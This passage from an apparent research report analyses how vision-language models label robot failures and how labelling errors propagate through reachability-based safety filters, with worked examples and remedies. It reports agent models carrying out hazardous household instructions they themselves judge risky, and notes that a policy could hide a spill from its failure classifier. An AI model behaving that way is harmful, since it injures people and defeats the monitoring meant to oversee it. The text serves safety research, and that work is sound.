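| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 0.64 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 0.61 |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 0.52 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B, Cosmos v2-8b, Cosmos v3 Super, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% to 1.6% | 100% | 0.50 to 0.51 |

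The best model missed 109 of the 250 failures and raised 12 false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B labeled all 500 images safe, although a reasoning version of the same model had scored 0.69 on finished attempts. Gemini Robotics-ER's score of 0.76 is close to the best score on finished attempts, but this is a coincidence, and neither score can be used to predict the other.

Many of the missed failures were probably contacts, since the simulator logs every touch, including ones barely visible in a small image. A toppled bottle should be easier to see, but the published results don't report the two kinds of failure separately. Some of the false alarms may come from the prompt, which also told the models to count a displaced object as a failure, while the labels counted only contact and toppling.

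For a safety filter, missing failures is a worse bias than raising false alarms. If a model labels a spill as safe, the spill gets a positive margin, and the backup may never learn to avoid the states that lead to it. The filter then lets the robot spill the candy without raising an alarm. A false alarm makes the robot avoid something harmless, which interferes with its task but is easier to notice, because the robot stops or takes a detour for no visible reason.

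RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures but also labeled nearly two thirds of the safe images as failures, so a filter built on its labels might hardly let the robot move. False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in ordinary use, where failures are much rarer than in this test. If 1% of frames showed a failure, about nine in ten of Gemini Robotics-ER's alarms would be false.

Models raise some false alarms because they mistake strange scenes for dangerous ones. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) asked several models about hazards and oddities separately and found that they often made this mistake. A shoe on a kitchen counter, for example, is odd but harmless. A test that allows only "safe" or "unsafe" can't show whether a model has recognised the danger or just reacted to something out of place.

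### Comparisons and short videos

Tabbara and colleagues asked models which of two images was safer, using 500 pairs. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 65.2% of them and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Several models chose the image in the same position nearly every time, whatever the images showed. Half of the pairs were hard by design, because both images were safe or both showed a failure. Comparisons could help make a margin more graded, but they don't establish where it should be zero, because the safer of two images may still show a failure.

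Video didn't help either. The models received windows of ten frames, about one second, and had to classify whether any frame contained a failure. Gemini Robotics-ER detected only 37.6% of the failures and GPT-5.5 detected 36.0%. Gemini Robotics-ER's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 on single images to 0.65 on windows. Its published overall accuracy fell from 0.758 to 0.547, which exaggerates the drop because more than two thirds of the windows were failures. Even a correct answer about a window would not identify which frame to label.

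Many errors may start with perception, because a model can't reliably apply a rule about the wine bottle if it can't tell whether the arm is holding the wine bottle or the milk. When asked which object the gripper was holding, if any, Gemini Robotics-ER was right 74.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 46.0% of the time. When asked which object was closest to the gripper, they were right 73.0% and 52.2% of the time, respectively.

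Nobody appears to have tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or other models of their generation on the same single-frame question. Their results on finished attempts give some reason to expect better scores, but how much better is unknown.

### Is a failure coming?

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested early warnings on recordings from three wheeled robots, two indoors and one in outdoor crowds. They labelled 34,912 frames by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle, and in one dataset also by contact. The cutoff for "unsafe" was 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the robot, and the cutoff for "potentially unsafe" was 0.8 to 1.2 metres.

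Three small open-weight models, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, received the last 2 to 32 frames, with or without readings from the robot's motion sensors and laser scanner. The models were fairly old by the time of the study in November 2026, with the first two dating from 2024 and 2025. In the best of the 96 configurations, a model recognised 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for calling every frame safe.

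Farooq and colleagues left the distance limits out of the prompt to avoid revealing how they had made the labels. The models may therefore have used different distances for "extreme proximity" from those used for the labels. For this kind of failure, a formula applied to the laser scanner's reading would work better than any of the models.

The models did better at giving some warning beforehand. A warning meant that the model answered "potentially unsafe" before one of the 86 unsafe events began. To be useful, the warning also had to arrive at the right time. The shortest useful lead time was

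$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{brake}} + T_{\text{margin}},$$

where the braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. A warning counted as actionable if it came at least this long before the event, but no more than 1 to 5 seconds earlier than that. With the most generous limit of 5 seconds, two configurations of InternVL compare as follows:

| Outcome for the 86 events | InternVL, 2 frames | InternVL, 6 frames |
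|---|---|---|
| Actionable warning | 19 (22%) | 18 (21%) |
| Too early | 49 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 |
| No warning | 7 | 2 |

With six frames, the model gave some warning before 98% of the events, but a model that always answered "potentially unsafe" would warn of every event and give the robot no useful information. The high share of early warnings suggests that the model also warns too readily, and a robot that acted on them would keep slowing down long before it had to. With the strictest limit of 1 second, the best result was 9 actionable warnings out of 86.

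InternVL's confidence did not indicate which of its answers were correct. When it was given 26 or more frames without sensor readings, it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL was consistently more confident in its correct answers, but it gave fewer warnings.

Predicting a failure also requires information that a camera image doesn't contain, such as how quickly the robot can brake. In a latent safety filter, the world model and the backup supply that information, so the vision-language model would only need to recognise the failure itself.

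The newest models recognise many hazards in advance when the hazard lies in the instruction. *Look Before You Jump In*, a household benchmark from November 2026, asked twelve models whether an instruction was risky in the scene they saw. Ten flagged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 77.7% and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 48.0%.

When the same models were told to carry out the instructions as agents, they caused harm in 37.4% of the hazardous episodes and refused safely in only 27.3%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70%. GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 88% to 96% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 63% to 70% of episodes. A model controlling a robot may therefore carry out an action it would call dangerous if asked, which is a reason to ask it separately whether the action is dangerous and let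 a filter act on the answer.

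## How do labelling errors spread through the safety value function?

The best vision-language model in the single-frame test missed 43.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe images. We can't infer from those rates alone how often a filter built on such labels would be wrong. The backup carries the effect of each label to other states, so one wrong label can change thousands of values or none.

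Labels affect the backup only through the classifier, so a wrong training label does no harm if the classifier still classifies the state correctly. A "labelling error" below therefore means a state whose margin has the wrong sign.

### A reassuring bound

If the margin we use differs from the correct margin by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, then the safety value also differs from the correct safety value by at most $\epsilon$.

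Without a discount, this follows from the definition. Each margin along any policy's trajectory changes by at most $\epsilon$, so the smallest one does too. Since that holds for every policy, the best score also changes by at most $\epsilon$.

With a discount, let $D$ be the largest difference between the two value functions. The minimum in the backup compares a margin, which changes by at most $\epsilon$, with a next value, which changes by at most $D$. Therefore

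$$D \le (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon + \gamma \max\{\epsilon, D\}.$$

If $D$ were larger than $\epsilon$, this would become $D \le (1-\gamma)\epsilon + \gamma D$, which simplifies to $D \le \epsilon$, a contradiction. So $D$ can't exceed $\epsilon$.

Errors in the margin therefore don't add up over time, but errors made while solving the reachability equation can. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) bounds the resulting error in the value by the size of the solver's error multiplied by the time remaining. With 20 seconds left, this bound allows a solver error of 0.01 per second to shift the value by up to 0.2, whereas a margin error of 0.01 never shifts it by more than 0.01.

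If a sensor misplaces an obstacle by 5 centimetres, the measured signed distance is off by at most 5 centimetres, and so is the undiscounted value. Raising the filter's threshold by 5 centimetres compensates for this error. Similarly, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves that if the critic's errors never exceed $\epsilon$, it can wrongly classify a state as safe only when the state's true value is within $\epsilon$ of zero.

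The bound is nearly useless for a classifier with margins of 1 and −1, because a wrong sign is an error of 2 and any two value functions between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2 anyway. Raising the threshold by 2 would make the filter refuse every action. A smoother margin reduces errors near the boundary, but a spill that the classifier mistakes for a clean table can still have a margin far above zero.

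### One false obstacle on a two-lane road

A road has two lanes, A and B, with 20 cells each, numbered 0 to 19. At every step, a car moves forward one cell and may change lane at the same time. It can't stop until it reaches the end, where it parks safely. The only real obstacle is in lane A at cell 6. The margin is −1 there and 1 in the other 39 states.

From cell 5, the car can always move to cell 6 of lane B, so only the obstacle's own cell is unsafe. Suppose the classifier mistakes a shadow at cell 6 of lane B for a second obstacle. Both moves from cell 5 now lead to a value of −1, so both states in cell 5 get −1. The next backup does the same to cell 4, and so on back to the start, until all 14 states in cells 0 to 6 are unsafe.

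| Real obstacles | Labelled obstacles | Truly unsafe states | States the filter calls unsafe | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6 | A6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A6 | A6 and B6 | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| A6 and B6 | A6 and B6 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| A6 and B6 | A6 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

In the second row, the classifier is right about 39 of 40 states (97.5%), but the value function has the right sign in only 27 of the 40 (67.5%). If the other lane had been clear, the false obstacle would have doomed only its own cell.

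Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, give the formula behind this. Let $D_i(\phi)$ be the set of states from which manoeuvre $\phi$ hits obstacle $i$. The states from which a collision is inevitable are

$$U = \bigcap_{\phi}\ \bigcup_i\ D_i(\phi).$$

A state is doomed if every manoeuvre hits some obstacle, even if different manoeuvres hit different obstacles. Computing the doomed states for each obstacle separately and then combining them swaps the order of "every manoeuvre" and "some obstacle", so it finds only the states where a single obstacle blocks every manoeuvre. On the road, no single obstacle does that from cells 0 to 5.

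This is the same problem as with the laptop and the vase, where the robot could avoid either object but not both. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that combining safe sets for individual obstacles can be too optimistic for the same reason. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, note that a new obstacle normally means recomputing the doomed states from scratch, and propose a way to add obstacles one at a time. We therefore can't work out the damage from labelling errors by testing each error alone, because it depends on which other states have failure labels, rightly or wrongly.

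### One missed obstacle

In the last row of the table, both obstacles are real but the classifier misses the one in lane B, so the filter marks 13 doomed states as safe. The fallback policy avoids lane A and steers into the obstacle the classifier missed.

By then a collision was unavoidable in either lane. The harmful mistake came earlier, when the filter let the car onto the road. If there had been a turning before cell 0, correct labels would have made the filter steer the car into it.

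The number of wrong values can also understate the danger. Suppose there is a third lane, C, which really is clear, and the car can move into any lane. Missing the obstacle in lane B now produces only one wrong value, in the obstacle's own cell. But lanes B and C both score 1, so the policy may choose either, and the filter won't intervene if the controller chooses lane B.

The maximum over actions picks the state with the best score, even when that score is wrong. Suppose a row of 20 obstacles blocks the way completely, and the classifier independently misses each one with a probability of 5%. The probability that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the way beyond a missed obstacle is clear, that one error makes every state from which the robot can reach the obstacle look safe. With a miss rate of 43.6%, the classifier misses at least one obstacle in a row of just two 68%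 of the time.

False alarms, by contrast, block the robot only if they close every opening, which is unlikely if there are 20 and easy if there is only one. Missed failures therefore do the most damage where there is actually no way through, and false alarms do the most damage where the only way through is narrow.

### What each kind of error can do

Lowering the margin in any state can lower safety values elsewhere but never raise them, because the lowest margin along each trajectory can only fall or stay the same. The same holds for the discounted backup, since lowering the margin never raises any term in it. So false-unsafe errors can only enlarge the unsafe set, and false-safe errors can only shrink it. When both occur, the unsafe set contains the one that false-safe errors alone would produce and lies within the one that false-unsafe errors alone would produce.

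Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, deliberately use this rule. Their network estimates safety values for changing obstacle layouts, but it accepts at most six round obstacles as input. When there are more, a program merges pairs of obstacles, replacing each pair it merges with a circle that covers both. This lowers the margin or leaves it unchanged everywhere, so it can make the robot too cautious but can't hide an obstacle.

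They say that false-unsafe errors only reduce performance, and that a safety monitor exists to rule out false-safe errors. This is true of the unsafe set, but a false-unsafe error can also mislead the fallback policy. On the road with one real and one false obstacle, both moves from cell 5 have a value of −1, so the fallback policy may choose either one. If the controller proposes moving into lane B, which is clear, the filter overrides it and may send the car into the real obstacle in lane A.

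How far an error spreads depends on what the robot can do. If the car could stop in any cell, the false obstacle would make only its own cell unsafe, because the car could wait in front of it. A bag of candy that is being yanked is more like the car that can't stop.

A limited horizon also keeps errors from spreading far. Jang and Xiao cap the margin at a constant $\delta$, which doesn't change the safe set. They prove that, with a top speed of $v$ and a remaining time of $\tau$, an obstacle further away than $v\tau + \delta$ has no effect on the value. At 1 metre per second, with one second left and a cap of 0.5 metres, that distance is 1.5 metres, so a false obstacle 2 metres away doesn't affect the value.

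Latent filters usually have no fixed horizon, but the discount similarly limits how far back a failure spreads. With margins of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, two obstacles side by side make only the 13 cells before them unsafe, however long the road is. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, they would make about 6,900 cells unsafe. A higher discount factor gives more warning of real failures but also spreads false alarms equally far.

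### Failures that last and failures that don't

Like a late label, a missed failure frame does not change the undiscounted unsafe set if a correctly labelled one is sure to follow, whatever the robot does. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, however, missing the first five frames of a spill shortens the warning from 13 steps to 8. If a failure lasts a single frame, like the hand brushing the hot pan, the classifier has no later frame in which to detect it.

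The table shows what the best vision-language model's error rates would imply if each label became a margin directly and every error were independent:

| Number of frames | Chance of missing every frame of a failure | Chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 21.8% |
| 100 | almost zero | 99.3% |

Because the worst moment decides the score, one correct label is enough to catch a lasting failure, but one false alarm is also enough to condemn a safe run. A robot with many routes to choose from may still find one without a false alarm. If it can't steer around them, the value falls quickly. Suppose the world model gives a 4.8% chance at every step of landing in a wrongly flagged state, whatever the robot does. The latent backup averages over the possible next states, so without a discount the value with $k$ steps to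 go is

$$V_k = 0.952\,V_{k-1} - 0.048, \qquad V_0 = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V_k = 2 \times 0.952^k - 1.$$

This is negative from 15 steps onwards, although nothing dangerous can happen.

The protection against missed failures also breaks down if the robot can keep the failure hidden. Suppose a classifier overlooks spilled candy whenever the gripper covers it. A policy that spills the candy and then holds the gripper over it never gets a negative margin, so the backup gives that plan a positive value. Even if the arm always moved away in the recordings, the trained policy can keep it in place.

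### Independent errors and shared ones

Real labelling errors are rarely independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a model that misses white candy on a white table in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

Suppose the model misses every frame of 40% of spills, because of colour or lighting, and only 6% of the frames in the others. Its overall miss rate is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.06$, the same 43.6% as before. But the chance of missing all five frames of a spill is now 40% instead of 1.6%. Clustering helps when the errors are false alarms, because fewer safe runs contain one, as in the earlier example of one misleading camera angle.

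Training a classifier on the labels makes this difference even larger. The hinge loss used for the candy bag gives a frame a negative margin when its share of failure labels is higher than the dataset's overall share. The model labels 56.4% of failures and 4.8% of safe frames as failures, so the overall share lies between the two. If the errors were independent and the network were trained on many similar frames of each kind without memorising individual labels, it would get every sign right, even though the labels miss nearly half of all failures.

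The white candy is different because no correct labels offset the wrong ones. The classifier learns that white candy on a white table is safe, and the backup treats it as safe from then on. Rare situations carry a similar risk. Jang and Xiao point out that the false-safe errors of learned reachability models concentrate in configurations that the training data rarely covers, such as crowded groups of obstacles.

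Training the critic for longer doesn't remove labelling errors. Discounting makes the critic's initial guess fade, but every backup uses the margin again. Targets that cover more future steps don't average the errors away either. Chen and colleagues take the worst margin over several future steps to stop the critic's own early mistakes from spreading, but a false alarm at any of those steps becomes the worst margin.

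Labelling errors do not show up in the training loss either. Cao and Bansal point out that when a world model is wrong, the gap between a critic's value and its training target can stay small because both depend on that model. Likewise, a critic can satisfy the safety Bellman equation exactly even when spilled candy is wrongly labelled safe.

### Would adding up costs be more forgiving?

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each failure frame and limits the expected total. In theory, this total is more sensitive to errors than the safety value is. If each cost is off by at most $\epsilon$, a discounted total can be off by as much as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The corresponding bound for the safety value is $\epsilon$.

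But scattered errors do less harm to a total. Compare two runs of 100 frames, labelled by the same vision-language model with independent errors. One is safe, and the other includes five frames of a real failure:

| | Safe run | Run with five failure frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of frames labelled as failures | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Chance that at least one frame has a failure label | 99.3% | 99.99% |

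The totals differ by 2.6 on average, so a learner trained on many runs can distinguish the two kinds. The value at the worst moment is almost always −1 in both.

The total does worse with brief failures. A collision that lasts one frame raises the average count by only about 0.5, but the count typically varies by about 2 between safe runs. A limit loose enough to allow for the false alarms would also allow that collision. Clustered errors also remove much of the total's advantage, since a robot that works for 100 frames in a wrongly flagged spot adds all 100 to the count.

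*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to include a budget in a reachability problem by tracking how much of it remains. If failure meant having more than ten flagged frames, an isolated false alarm would no longer make a run count as a failure, but neither would a short real failure.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers have deliberately added wrong labels in several experiments, but none of those experiments uses the safety Bellman backup. Low and colleagues, for example, flipped labels that fed into a summed cost.

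Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, train a robot policy on short sequences of actions that carry a "positive" or "negative" label. A critic trained on summed rewards assigns the labels, marking the best 30% of sequences in each task as positive. The robot later runs with the label set to "positive". To test the effect of errors, they flipped a share of the labels before training the policy. In a separate control, they shuffled all the labels within each task, which leaves the proportions unchanged but makes the labels uninformative. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks:

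| Labels | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| As the critic assigned them | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| Shuffled | 81.7% | 39.6% |

Flipping 20% of the labels led to a loss of about four points, compared with about five and a half for uninformative labels. This means that flipping 20% removed roughly three quarters of the benefit of informative labels. Flipping 10% removed half or more. One reason may be that positive labels are the minority. If positive and negative labels are equally likely to be flipped, flipping 20% of all labels makes 37% of the resulting positive labels wrong.

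The policy also trained on human demonstrations three times as often as on the robot's own recordings, and the demonstrations' labels were not flipped. A failure classifier might lack this help. Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic errors in rare recovery situations pose a different risk from random flips.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests how false alarms affect a language model that plans moves in five small grid worlds. After each step, the model receives only a signal of whether the move was dangerous. It then writes safety rules for itself and tries again. Gallego added false warnings to safe steps but never removed a real one, so the test does not cover missed dangers.

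When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, performance fell by 15% on average, but the effect varied widely between worlds. Two showed no loss at any noise level, while one lost 59%. In that world, the agent had to avoid a forbidden tile even when no supervisor was present. In another, a boat race, the agent did worse with false warnings on 5% of safe steps than at any higher rate. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings were enough to confuse the agent but too few for it to start distrusting them. With three runs per setting, this result could also be chance.

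Because warnings might be wrong, some of the model's rules required a warning in at least two attempts before treating a move as dangerous. The safety Bellman backup can't apply a similar check, because it uses each margin as given.

*LiSA* (2026) studies AI agents that learn safety rules from users' reports of failures, some of which the experimenters flipped. An existing method that turns reports into broad guidance was the best baseline when the reports were correct, but its performance dropped sharply when some were wrong, because one false report could affect many later decisions. A method that looks up similar past cases declined more gradually but generalised less well to new cases. The backup is more like the first method, since it applies one state's label to every state that leads to it.

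Cao and Bansal come closest to testing directly how labelling errors spread, but they make the dynamics wrong and leave the labels correct. They use the discounted safety backup with labels of 1 and −1. Their simulated car trained on 1,500 trajectories over normal ground, then crossed a slippery zone that made it go 1.5 times as fast. The earlier latent filters they tested let the car collide because the filters' safety estimates hardly changed in the slippery zone. Their own method, which becomes more cautious when the world model's predictions fail, prevented the collision. It would not detect a wrong label, because a world model can predict a spill perfectly while the classifier wrongly classifies it as safe.

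Nobody appears to have published an experiment that flips failure labels, retrains the classifier and the critic, and measures the resulting unsafe set. The simulated car that Nakamura and colleagues used would suit this experiment, because a grid solver can compute the true unsafe set for comparison. Flipping labels at random would probably make the method look more robust than it is, since the classifier can average out such errors. A harder and more realistic test would flip every label in one region, such as all frames in which the car touches one side of the obstacle.

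## How can labelling errors be found and contained?

Missed failures and false alarms need opposite corrections, so reducing one often increases the other. Reducing both requires more information, such as more frames of the same event or a second opinion.

| Remedy | Errors it reduces | Main cost | Tested in a safety filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold on the safety value | Late labels, small errors in the value | More needless stops | Yes |
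| Heavier loss on missed failures | Missed failures that the labels catch occasionally | More false alarms | Only to train a value function with a known margin |
| Treating unfamiliar states as failures | Errors where data is scarce | Forbids safe states that nobody recorded | Yes |
| Voting over neighbouring frames | Scattered errors of both kinds | Misses very brief failures | No |
| Smooth margin | Isolated wrong labels | Can erase small real hazards | Yes |
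| Conformal calibration | Errors measured against the labels | More needless stops | Yes |
| Human review of uncertain labels | Errors the labelling model is unsure about | People's time | No, but tested in a mine |
| Auditing by effect | Errors that change the unsafe set most | Computing time | No |

The tests in filters all used correct or nearly correct labels, so they show what a remedy does to a filter but not how well the remedy works when labels are wrong.

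### More caution

Many filters use a positive threshold to allow for errors in the critic, and this also compensates for late labels. In the earlier example, missing the first five frames of a spill cut the warning to 8 steps. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 extends it to 15.

A threshold can't help with a spill that the classifier misses completely, because the states leading to it look just like safe ones. A higher threshold also makes false alarms spread further. In the earlier example of random false alarms at every step, a threshold of 0.3 makes the filter refuse safe states with 9 steps to go instead of 15.

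A heavier loss acts on the classifier instead. Suppose we multiply the failure part of the hinge loss by $w$, and let $q$ be the share of all labels that say "failure". The classifier then gives a negative margin to any kind of frame whose own share of failure labels exceeds

$$\frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

If 10% of the frames in the recordings show a failure, the best vision-language model in the single-frame test would label about 10% of frames as failures, given its error rates in that test. The cutoff is then 10% for $w = 1$ and 5.2% for $w = 2$, so doubling the weight recovers kinds of spill that the model recognises in only 5% to 10% of frames. But at $w = 3$ the cutoff falls to 3.6%. The model wrongly flags 4.8% of ordinary safe frames, so the classifier would call ordinary safe frames failures too. No weight will help with white candy on a white table if the model never recognises it.

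*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses a heavier loss when the value network gives a positive value to a state whose training target is negative. It multiplies the usual error by 100 and by the network's value. The targets come from simulated trajectories with a known margin, so this corrects the network's errors, not the labels. The final training stage, which includes this loss, enlarged the set of states that could be verified as safe by 14% for a simulated race car and by less than 1% for a drone with 13 state variables. That stage also lowers the learning rate, so the loss may not explain the whole gain.

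A filter can also treat unfamiliar states as failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) combines this with a labelled failure set. In its tests on a simulated car, the failure classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, depending on the training data. With little data and a weak classifier, an ordinary latent filter became unreliable, while the one that also avoided unfamiliar states remained robust. This comes close to testing how classifier errors affect a latent filter, but the missing data that caused the errors also weakened the world model. The method wouldn't catch white candy that appears often in the recordings, because it would be familiar.

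### Voting over neighbouring frames

A lasting failure appears in several frames, so we can require a minimum number of them to be labelled as failures before counting it as a failure. The table applies this rule to five frames, using the same model's error rates. In the "clustered" columns, the average rates are the same, but the model misses every frame of 40% of failures and flags every frame of 4% of safe scenes, and its other errors are independent.

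| Failure labels required | Failures caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Failures caught, clustered errors | False alarms, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 98.4% | 21.8% | 60% | 7.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 88.2% | 2.1% | 60% | 4.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 61.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 4.0% |

A single frame catches 56.4% of failures with 4.8% false alarms. If errors are independent, requiring three failure labels out of five nearly eliminates false alarms but catches only a few more failures than a single frame does. Under the same assumption, requiring two out of five catches far more failures and cuts false alarms by more than half.

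Two failure labels can be enough because a failure label from this model is stronger evidence than a safe label. The model labels real failures as "failure" 11.75 times as often as it does safe frames (56.4% against 4.8%), but labels them "safe" about half as often (43.6% against 95.2%). Two failure labels and three safe ones therefore favour a failure by $11.75^2 \times 0.458^3$, or about 13 to 1. That is convincing if failures and safe scenes are equally common. If only 1% of scenes are failures, the chance of a real failure is still about 12%, and it is better to require three failure labels.

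Clustering removes nearly all of this benefit. Voting cannot correct the model when it misses a failure in every frame or flags a safe scene in every frame. Frames taken further apart, or from another camera, would help more than five nearly identical ones. Combining different models has the same problem, since detectors of finished attempts often failed on the same recordings.

A vote also discards failures too short to win it, such as a hand brushing a hot pan for one frame. Delay matters less when labellers work from recordings, because they can use later frames.

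In the closest real test of voting across frames, Tabbara and colleagues showed models ten frames at once. If Gemini Robotics-ER had judged each frame separately with independent errors, and one failure label had been enough to flag the window, it would have caught at least 56% of the failures and raised false alarms on 39% of the safe windows. It actually caught 37.6%, with false alarms on 8.0%. The model gave one answer for the whole window, so the test shows that adding frames to a prompt doesn't do the same job as a vote, but not how well a vote would work.

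### Smooth margins and isolated labels

A margin whose slope never exceeds $L$ needs a distance of at least $2\delta/L$ to change from $\delta$ to $-\delta$. If a frame wrongly labelled as a failure lies closer than that to many correctly labelled safe frames, the margin can't reach zero hinge loss on all of them, and training usually fits the more numerous safe labels instead of the wrong one. With $\delta = 0.1$ and the slope of 0.02 that LatentCBF aimed for on its robot arm, the minimum distance is 10 units in the latent space.

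This protection is weaker near the boundary. The sign loss in LatentCBF uses $\delta = 0$, so the protection depends on the surrounding margins. A state with margin $m$ guarantees the sign only within a distance of $m/L$, which is 25 units when $m = 0.5$ but one unit when $m = 0.02$. The gradient penalty also discourages steep slopes but doesn't forbid them, and training applies it only at points between safe and failed latent states.

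Smoothness doesn't prevent the classifier from learning a cluster of wrong labels if the cluster is large enough for the margin to fall below zero and rise again. Smoothness can also erase a real hazard that occupies only a small part of the latent space. In the training data, a correct label for such a hazard and an isolated mistake both appear as one failure frame surrounded by safe ones.

Like LatentCBF, Tabbara and colleagues' comparison of pretrained vision backbones used a gradient penalty. The slight rise in missed failures in LatentCBF's car simulation could be an early sign that smoothing erases hazards, although the hazards there were two large circles.

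### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration uses held-out data to choose a threshold and bound how often the result is wrong. Feng, Qiu and Bansal apply it to a learned value function $V_\theta$. They look for a correction $c$ such that, with confidence of at least $1-\beta$,

$$P\big(V(s) \le 0 \ \big|\ V_\theta(s) > c\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the true value and $s$ is a random state. They set $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, so at most one in a thousand of the states that pass the threshold should be unsafe.

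Such extreme confidence is possible because simulated tests take little compute. Suppose we draw $n$ random states that pass the threshold, follow the fallback policy from each, and see no failures. If more than 0.1% of all states that pass the threshold were unsafe, the chance of seeing no failures would be below $0.999^n$, which falls to $10^{-16}$ at about 36,800 tests.

For the race car, the correction was 0.12. Without a filter, a controller trained to imitate an expert crashed in all 30 simulated runs, after an average of 36 metres. When it started from verified states and used a filter based on the learned value function, it never crashed in runs of 25 seconds and averaged 187 metres.

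All of these tests use the margin to decide whether the car has left the track. If the map omitted a stretch of kerb, driving over it would count as safe, and the method could still report 99.9%. With a learned classifier, the guarantee would limit only how many states lead to what the classifier labels as failure. The figure is also an average over random states, and a robot may spend much of its time in the few states that the guarantee doesn't cover.

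Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter for their rice bottle on real spills. They recorded 50 tilts that caused a spill and noted the highest failure probability the world model predicted for each. To let through at most 12% of spills, they set the alarm threshold at the sixth lowest of these probabilities, which was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with a touch sensor. The 14% spill rate in the later trials is consistent with the target. The camera-only filter stopped so many harmless tilts of an empty bottle because its threshold was so low.

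This guarantee also depends on the labels, because only labelled spills enter the calibration. Suppose the labeller and the detector miss the same 40% of spills, and the threshold lets through 12% of the rest. The miss rate measured in calibration is 12%, but the true rate is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.12$, or about 47%.

Random labelling errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 recordings labelled as spills contain no spill, and the detector correctly passes 9 of those 10. If it passes 12 of the 100 in total, it misses only 3 of the 90 real spills, or 3.3%, so the threshold is much stricter than intended.

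The theory of noisy labels in conformal prediction fits both examples:

- *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) notes that standard methods are too cautious under certain kinds of random error, and develops versions that adapt to the errors.
- *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold without any clean labels if the noise level is known. It assumes that, for a given true label, errors don't depend on the image. A model that misses white candy because the table is white breaks this assumption.
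- *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a guarantee for noisy labels does not automatically hold for the true ones. It describes a condition under which it does, which is that the true labels must agree with the model's predictions at least as often as the noisy labels do at the chosen threshold. A blind spot shared by the labeller and the classifier can violate this.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) left open whether conformal risk control, a more general method, is also robust to label noise.

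A limit on false alarms does not ensure that failures are caught, because a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore calibrates a threshold that both limits false alarms and guarantees that a minimum share of failures is caught early. The paper dates a failure to when it becomes apparent or when a human operator would take over, so the guarantee depends on that judgement. The threshold that Agrawal and colleagues calibrated for their photographs applies only to the similarity measure, because calibrating the value function would require true labels for the unsafe set.

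### Sending uncertain cases to people

A labelling model can pass its least certain answers to a person. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, tested this in an underground mine, where a vision-language model watches for breaches of 35 safety rules. From three video frames, it gives a probability to each rule and to "no violation". The entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty, and is zero when one answer has all the probability. The test set had 862 clips:

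| Clips | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 732 with a violation | 547 | 185 |
| 130 without a violation | 55 | 75 |

The model's published precision was 88%, but it flagged 75 of the 130 clips that contained no violation. Precision stayed high because 85% of all clips contained a violation.

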